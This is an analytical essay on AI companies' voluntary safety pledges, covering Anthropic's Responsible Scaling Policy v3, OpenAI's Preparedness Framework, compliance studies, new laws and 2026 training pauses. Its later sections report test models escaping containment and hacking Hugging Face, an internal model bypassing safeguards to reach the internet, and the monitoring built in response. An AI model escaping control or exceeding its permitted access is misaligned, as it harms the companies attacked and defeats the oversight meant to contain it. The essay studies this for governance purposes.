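The argument that a second unsafe model adds little danger is strongest for misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. It is much weaker for a model that might escape human control, because a company's model is no less dangerous when a rival's is also uncontrolled. Google DeepMind's 2025 text partly reflects this difference. It lists competitors' weaker safeguards as a factor in deciding whether a model is safe to release despite the risk of misuse, but not for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers all three areas its framework tracks, including AI that improves itself.

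OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this changes the group's judgement. The group has a lot of discretion, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies lack clear methods for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

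The developers were more open than the Swiss National Bank, which did not publish its condition for abandoning the floor. Anyone who read Anthropic's footnote knew that its pledge might weaken if competitors were careless. But readers still had to trust the developer to judge whether the condition had been met.

### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough study of whether companies kept such promises, focusing on the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They then searched for evidence that each of the 16 signers had met them, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

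| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 signers | 53% |
| Seven signers of July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight signers of September 2023 | 44.6% |
| OpenAI (highest) | 83.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the top three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to give a federal institute access to their models.

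A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required the signers to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe how they guard their weights, so the 17% may reflect secrecy as much as weak security. It does show that outsiders had almost no way to check an important promise.

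High scores also need careful interpretation. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

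The scores also can't show that the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers scored higher simply because the commitments fitted what they were already doing. None of the indicators required a company to hold back a model, so even a perfect score would not show how a company would behave when keeping a promise would hurt its business. Investors' confidence in the Swiss floor was similarly untested in the summer of 2014, when the central bank had not had to defend it for nearly two years.

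There is less evidence on the pledges to pause, and much of it comes from the companies. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several lapses. It had completed its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It deserves some credit for publishing the list, but it was judging its own conduct and could relax a deadline it had just missed.

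### How far the pledges became law

Company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to Williams and Freund. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves and may rewrite, and to send the state regular reports on catastrophic risk. It sets no minimum level of safety for models.

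Developers often revise their frameworks. Anthropic had issued four versions by May 2025, and Google DeepMind issued three between May 2024 and September 2025, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Revisions have added some risks to the frameworks and removed others. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed AI-driven persuasion from its framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies.

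A company can also keep its legal duties apart from its other promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under the law. A promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore have no legal force, even in California.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to the California law. Large developers will have to publish and follow their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with an agreed start date of 1 January 2027.

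The European Union comes closest to requiring a level of safety. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the act binds them either way. Signers promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. They write the criteria for this themselves, in a framework they give to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. The act's obligations for these models began in August 2025, and its timetable gave the Commission the power to fine companies from August 2026. A European regulator can therefore challenge a company's criteria as too weak, whereas the California law mainly holds a company to what it has written.

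The code and the voluntary frameworks have much in common. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code and partly on its own survey of company policies.

A pledge may also gain legal force without a new law. If people harmed by an AI system sue, a court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, often by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford argues that a safety practice that began as a voluntary commitment can become the standard in such a case, once experts endorse it and enough companies follow it. This would make it more expensive for a company to abandon the practice alone. But if most developers abandoned it together, a court would have less reason to find any of them careless.

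## February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which no longer promised a pause. In the previous version, Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company had never had to pause under that commitment.

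### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

In version 3.0, Anthropic lists two sets of measures for each level of capability: those it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks every frontier developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. It writes of the second set, which are recommendations, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
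|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as today's | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier ones | Extend today's protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much tighter security |
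| Sabotage important work that people trust it with | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the model will not do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, above all AI research | Ambitious security projects, full records of AI development, alignment tests, outside review of its risk reports | An argument that also covers powerful states, malicious insiders and the model's own goals |

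The largest reduction was in security. The old policy implied that Anthropic would protect its most capable models against theft by state-backed hackers. Williams and Freund point out that this standard now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic also dropped a duty to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

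Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and the roughly annual outside check on procedure.

The first of two additions is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress publicly. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it has missed them.

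The second addition is a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must estimate the risk from its public models, and from internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. An outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewer must then see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. This requirement did not apply to Anthropic's models in February 2026, though the company was already running trial reviews.

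### A cost that Anthropic expected but had not yet paid

Anthropic argues that the total risk to the world depends on every developer, so the world would become less safe if one company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on without them. The developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", it says, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events.

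Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". In the announcement, Anthropic also says it put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It therefore withdrew the promise because of a cost it might face later, whereas the Swiss central bank gave up its floor after the cost had jumped.

The company expected the next levels to be much harder. According to Karnofsky in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed hackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest level of security for model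 weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the missing safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would undermine the point of the policy.

The evidence for the two parts of this forecast is uneven. RAND's assessment gives good reason to doubt that the safeguards would be ready in time, but the claim that competitors would carry on regardless was untested because no leading developer had paused. The argument also assumes that a company that stops training new models can soon no longer do useful safety research. It could keep studying its existing models, although the results would matter less as competitors moved on.

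### Appendix A, scenario by scenario

Anthropic still promises delays in some cases. In an appendix, it makes three "competitor-contingent commitments", two of which can require a delay. Those two apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

In the first scenario, Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and pausing shrinks that lead. As an invented example, Anthropic might be nine months ahead and consider a lead of three months or more significant. If its competitors keep up their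 speed, the duty lasts about six months, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

The second scenario, in which competitors have strong safety measures, applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that this amounts to being as responsible as the least responsible major rival. That is too harsh on the duty itself, which is to keep up with careful companies, but a single careless competitor at the frontier does cancel it.

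The third scenario applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces the main risks significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent does, and that Anthropic could adopt the safeguard for about the same cost or less. Anthropic must then make "a significant effort" to catch up, but need not delay anything. Of the three scenarios, only this one applies to models of any capability.

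Anthropic judges for itself whether a scenario applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, decides on development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' systems. If Anthropic uses that argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

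Under the old escape clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if it found that a competitor was careless, so its promise held when it did not know what competitors were doing. Appendix A requires a delay only if Anthropic has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful, so the same uncertainty now frees it from having to delay.

Evidence about competitors will be scarce. In the Q&A in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He therefore opposed a stricter version, in which Anthropic would pause unless it had such evidence. He describes the appendix as an attempt to signal intentions and thinks both its benefits and its drawbacks are "pretty low".

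### The case that the old rule was unworkable

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and denied that the company was making a U-turn (quoted in Mowshowitz).

Karnofsky gives a more specific defence, that the old rule was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have badly hurt the company with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone.

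Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he had an interest in describing the old rule as harmful. But his disclosure is embarrassing for an insider to make, and it fits the company's admission two weeks earlier that it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research. Anthropic could instead have let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky considers outside review too experimental to require below a very high level of capability, because few organisations are both expert and independent enough, and Anthropic could hardly answer an unfair verdict in public if the evidence was confidential.

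Karnofsky's other main argument is that a pause would come too early to convince anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that its models gave amateurs little help with biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped during this "grey zone" would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for competitors to raise money and recruit. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in other circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

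Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He says some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each party also gains when the other holds back. To distinguish the two situations, he would have to show that some companies would refuse even a joint pause. He seems to believe they would, but he names no companies and gives no evidence.

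Anthropic could have kept the old promise until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky thought this defensible but worse, because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from, and other companies would have learned from a last-minute exit that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Most of the critics Mowshowitz quotes did not think a past promise was reason enough for Anthropic to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but still concluded that it had "importantly broke[n] promises, that people relied upon".

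Whether Anthropic had made a promise depends partly on what its staff told people. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka says that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would keep the company from backing out later. In one such exchange, which is public, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the words "we commit to pause the scaling". Hubinger now says that he was explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that the first version of the policy, and statements by many staff including himself, made the commitments look far firmer than they turned out to be. He calls this "pretty poor judgement".

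Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had relied on the promise. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave some, saying that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed that it had been meant to weaken regulation.

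The written terms allowed Anthropic to withdraw the promise under its general power to amend the policy. It did not use the escape clause, since it did not claim that any competitor had met that clause's conditions. The power to amend covers every sentence in the document, so having that power doesn't settle whether the company misled people. Anthropic followed its own rules for changing the policy, but it broke a promise that it had let many people believe was firm.

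The critics also feared for other pledges. Mowshowitz argues that only public anger enforced such promises, and that Anthropic should now say "intends" instead of "committed". That anger discourages companies from abandoning pledges, and Karnofsky wants less of it. He would like people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. But a company with poor reasons for a revision would benefit as much as one with good reasons, unless outsiders could tell them apart.

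Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, began with a negative view of the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its models added. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They had never expected Anthropic to pause and thought the promise was conditional, so they saw its withdrawal as a smaller loss than others did.

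Williams and Freund still have serious reservations. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have caused a scandal, but they think a report admitting to high risk will not. Anthropic also sets its own goals and grades its own progress. It could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval for releasing the most capable models, without giving up much. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the retreat but not the added openness. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up slowly, with no single moment that causes alarm.

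Their preference for the third option rests on a prediction that Anthropic would not have kept its promise. Karnofsky's remarks support that prediction, since he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. But Anthropic withdrew the promise early, so the prediction can no longer be tested.

### Causes other than competition

Anthropic names two other causes, vague thresholds and an "anti-regulatory political climate". In 2023 it had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would help impose safeguards on everyone. Hubinger says the whole approach depended on turning company policies into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely. But Karnofsky says he had known this for some time and it did not prompt the rewrite. The lack of regulation helps explain why pausing alone looked like such a disadvantage, but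 not why the change came in February 2026.

Anthropic also has some control over the political climate. Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for laws that would solve it. A commenter on LessWrong wanted Anthropic's leaders to say publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models is unlikely to have prompted the rewrite, although the two coincided and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* raised the connection in its headline. According to Thomas, staff were discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and many could see drafts close to the final text at least three months before its release. The dispute could have affected the final timing, since Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the changes only "very recently", but nobody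 has produced evidence that it did.

Vague thresholds probably mattered more than competition. Even without competitors, it would be hard to justify stopping work for years over a test result that experts interpret differently. Competition made the problem worse because a wrong call would do more damage. Critics on LessWrong also pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stand to make from its growth, which would make a pause unattractive to them whatever other companies did. Competition best explains why Anthropic expected a pause to be so damaging, while the vague thresholds explain why it withdrew the promise early, since the prospect of that damage was already affecting how staff assessed models.

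### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

Some of the revisions strengthened oversight. Since version 3.2, in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. This partly answers the complaint that the company evaluates itself. Version 3.4 loosened the requirement for sharing reports internally. Anthropic now has to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

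Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated research twice. Version 3.1 specified that AI must double the overall rate of progress, not just the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 added that a model does not cross the threshold if progress is constant or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. For example, if progress would have halved without AI tools but holds steady with them, the model stays below the threshold. Version 3.0 tied this threshold to the definition of "highly capable", so the change probably also narrows the cases in which Appendix A can require a delay.

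The new reports and goals have produced some results. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. That part of its case does not compare them with competitors' models. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October Anthropic completed a goal due by 1 January 2027, having built an automated system to find ways around its filters for biological weapons and judged it against the results of its public bounty programme. Anthropic set the goal itself, was moderately confident of reaching it, and made its own judgement that it had done so.

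The three scenarios in Appendix A have not changed since February. In version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and in the current text it says that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company was already free to pause, and this wording does not require it to.

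## July to December 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic slow training despite the cost

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if competitors didn't, no leading developer had stopped training over safety concerns. OpenAI did so that summer, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model. Each company stopped only part of its work, for weeks or months. But no law required this, and both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

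### OpenAI's promise comes due

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a second problem. After a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given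 only a general goal.

OpenAI had promised in April 2025 to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model would need. On Astra, it paused only the activities that did not yet meet a new set of security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those controls count as the missing standard. If they do, the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began, because OpenAI only had to specify the safeguards. A separate rule in the framework still required adequate protection during development, and pausing the work that lacked it was a reasonable way to comply. If the controls don't count, OpenAI should have stopped everything. OpenAI had not made clear which reading was right. In the 2025 framework, it wrote that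 it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after reporting that Astra might have reached that level.

OpenAI does deserve credit for acting on a suspicion. It had an incentive to play down its model's abilities, much like the one Karnofsky had described at Anthropic. Yet the day after it concluded that Astra might have crossed the threshold, it announced this publicly. It may have found this easier because it did not read its own rule as requiring a complete stop.

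### What OpenAI stopped and what it changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a broader slowdown. For two weeks the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models to test the safeguards. Much of the work on Astra was also waiting for more secure computing environments, and safety research had priority.

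Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer products and other research continued during the pause, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Even on this schedule, a model could continue for about an hour after the system first flagged a serious problem.

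These checks go beyond the written framework in one respect. The framework called for extra safeguards against a model's own behaviour during development mainly at the Critical level, but OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model it had rated only "High".

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) reported that officials had told reporters Astra could find more security flaws than OpenAI's best public model. OpenAI had also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Astra was on the market by November, so the episode delayed its release by less than four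 months.

OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the document dated from 2023, when the dangers it covered were still hypothetical. Most of the changes OpenAI announced called for earlier checks and stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended before training proceeds. This is some evidence that the company wasn't trying to escape its rules just as they began to constrain it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

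It is less clear who inside the company applies these rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In September OpenAI again delayed the training of its most powerful models. An internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

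### A competitor that saw no need to pause

OpenAI announced its August pause while Anthropic, its closest competitor, kept working. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Both companies were preparing to go public, so a delayed model could have hurt OpenAI with investors as well as customers.

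Karnofsky had not believed that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a safety policy. OpenAI's pause counts against that view, though he could reply that two weeks is not significant. OpenAI also did not invoke, in its statements of 7 and 18 August, the clause in its framework that allows weaker safeguards when another developer is careless.

The pause is an imperfect test of the pledge because OpenAI had another reason to pause. It had just learned that it could not contain its own models, and any company would want to fix that before training more powerful ones. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but Altman had blamed that incident for a pause in July. It is therefore unclear whether the Critical threshold alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

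OpenAI also had to consider its staff. Its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and its head of ethics had all recently left. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, competition for researchers gave the company a reason to slow down despite the pressure to compete for customers.

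Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

His account flatters his own company. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may cite a safety practice whether or not it swayed them, which would mislead competitors about its importance. He also objects that Anthropic is at the same time encouraging others to race towards more powerful AI.

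### Anthropic delays its next model

By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He changed his mind, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable group could cause catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

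On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was still unsatisfactory in January.

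Anthropic took several other steps at the same time:

- It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.
- It is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, according to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong.

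Amodei called these actions voluntary and unilateral. He presented most of them as experiments, not permanent commitments, though he hopes to formalise them over time. Anthropic can therefore drop the 14-day wait without breaking a promise, which it could not have done with the pause it pledged in 2023.

One statement in the essay sounds like the old pledge. Amodei believes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable and that companies can build AI safely, but he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not make this commitment conditional on what competitors do. He also gives no test for whether the belief has changed, so outsiders could not hold Anthropic to the commitment.

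### What six weeks cost

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Chinese developers may also be closer than he suggests. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best public American ones, though the gap between unreleased models could be larger.

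Anthropic also has large bills to pay whether or not it trains a new model. In a securities filing of 2 November, it disclosed about 895 billion dollars in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If we assume for illustration that it must spend that money evenly over ten years, six weeks of spending would come to about 10 billion dollars. The delay wastes only a fraction of that, since Anthropic can use the same computers to serve customers and do other research. But with commitments this large, a company could not stop training for years without losing most of its income or finding new investors.

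OpenAI has published less about its costs. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Unlike the expense of a pause, this expense continues for as long as the monitoring does, and a competitor that skips monitoring saves the money.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is some evidence against the idea that investors punish any company that slows down, though it is weak because other news may have moved the price that day. Investors may have expected the delay to do little harm, or may have worried more about an accident.

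The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will have little effect on the pace of progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's modelling, which compares the delay with the 14-day wait and with the longer wait that Amodei wants governments to require.

| Measure | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
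| A 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | The same two milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Even so, a 42-day delay apparently slows progress towards dangerous capabilities by only a small fraction of that time, because Anthropic's research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use what its researchers have learned since November. A wait has more effect because it applies to each new model, and each model helps build the next.

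These estimates come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. He assumes that developers would keep the 14-day wait throughout, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

If the estimate is roughly right, Amodei overstates what Anthropic gave up, at least in the long race. The company may still lose sales because its next model arrives later. The estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay, which was to improve security before the model's weights exist and can be stolen. Six weeks could reduce the risk of theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

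### Whether outsiders can check a delay

Anthropic announced on 30 November that a training run planned for that month would begin in January. It had not published the original start date, and outsiders had to take its word for both dates. Companies also postpone training for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished software. To confirm that safety caused the delay, someone would need to see the earlier schedule and know whether everything else was ready.

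In early September, after Anthropic temporarily changed its pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic, with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September and has since begun. OpenAI started a pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

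OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, which would support the idea of a race to the top. But the White House had also called for such evaluators across the industry, and OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people after the summer's incidents.

METR has shown that outsiders with enough access can measure a company's pace. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public still had to trust METR's judgement. An evaluator with that kind of access could confirm a delay if the company showed it the plans.

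### Attempts to slow down together

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Critics accused them of being naive about China and of seeking rules that would protect their own companies. Others asked why the signatories wanted the government to step in when they could stop their own work.

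In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes the letter as a call to build the means of slowing down later. The letter did not ask for an immediate pause. One signer he quotes, the policy writer Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown in which progress would still be faster than it was that summer.

The signers replied to the critics that each company feels trapped by the others. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thought the American developers saw themselves as locked in a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed. He argued that the situation had become so dangerous that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop.

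Irving's argument depends on how large a company thinks the danger is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying on gives a company an advantage worth 5 and adds a risk that it values at 2. Whatever its competitors do, carrying on leaves it 3 better off, or 3 worse off if it comes to value the added risk at 8. Mowshowitz did not think the danger had reached the point where stopping was better, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently put the danger somewhere between these two levels, since they slowed down without stopping.

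In a report that Fudan University summarises, Anthropic proposed a pause that would take effect only if leading developers in several countries all stopped and could verify that the others had.

After the Hugging Face incident, Altman also said on a podcast that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt. In August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace "across labs and across countries". On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports no offer from either company to match a particular pause by the other.

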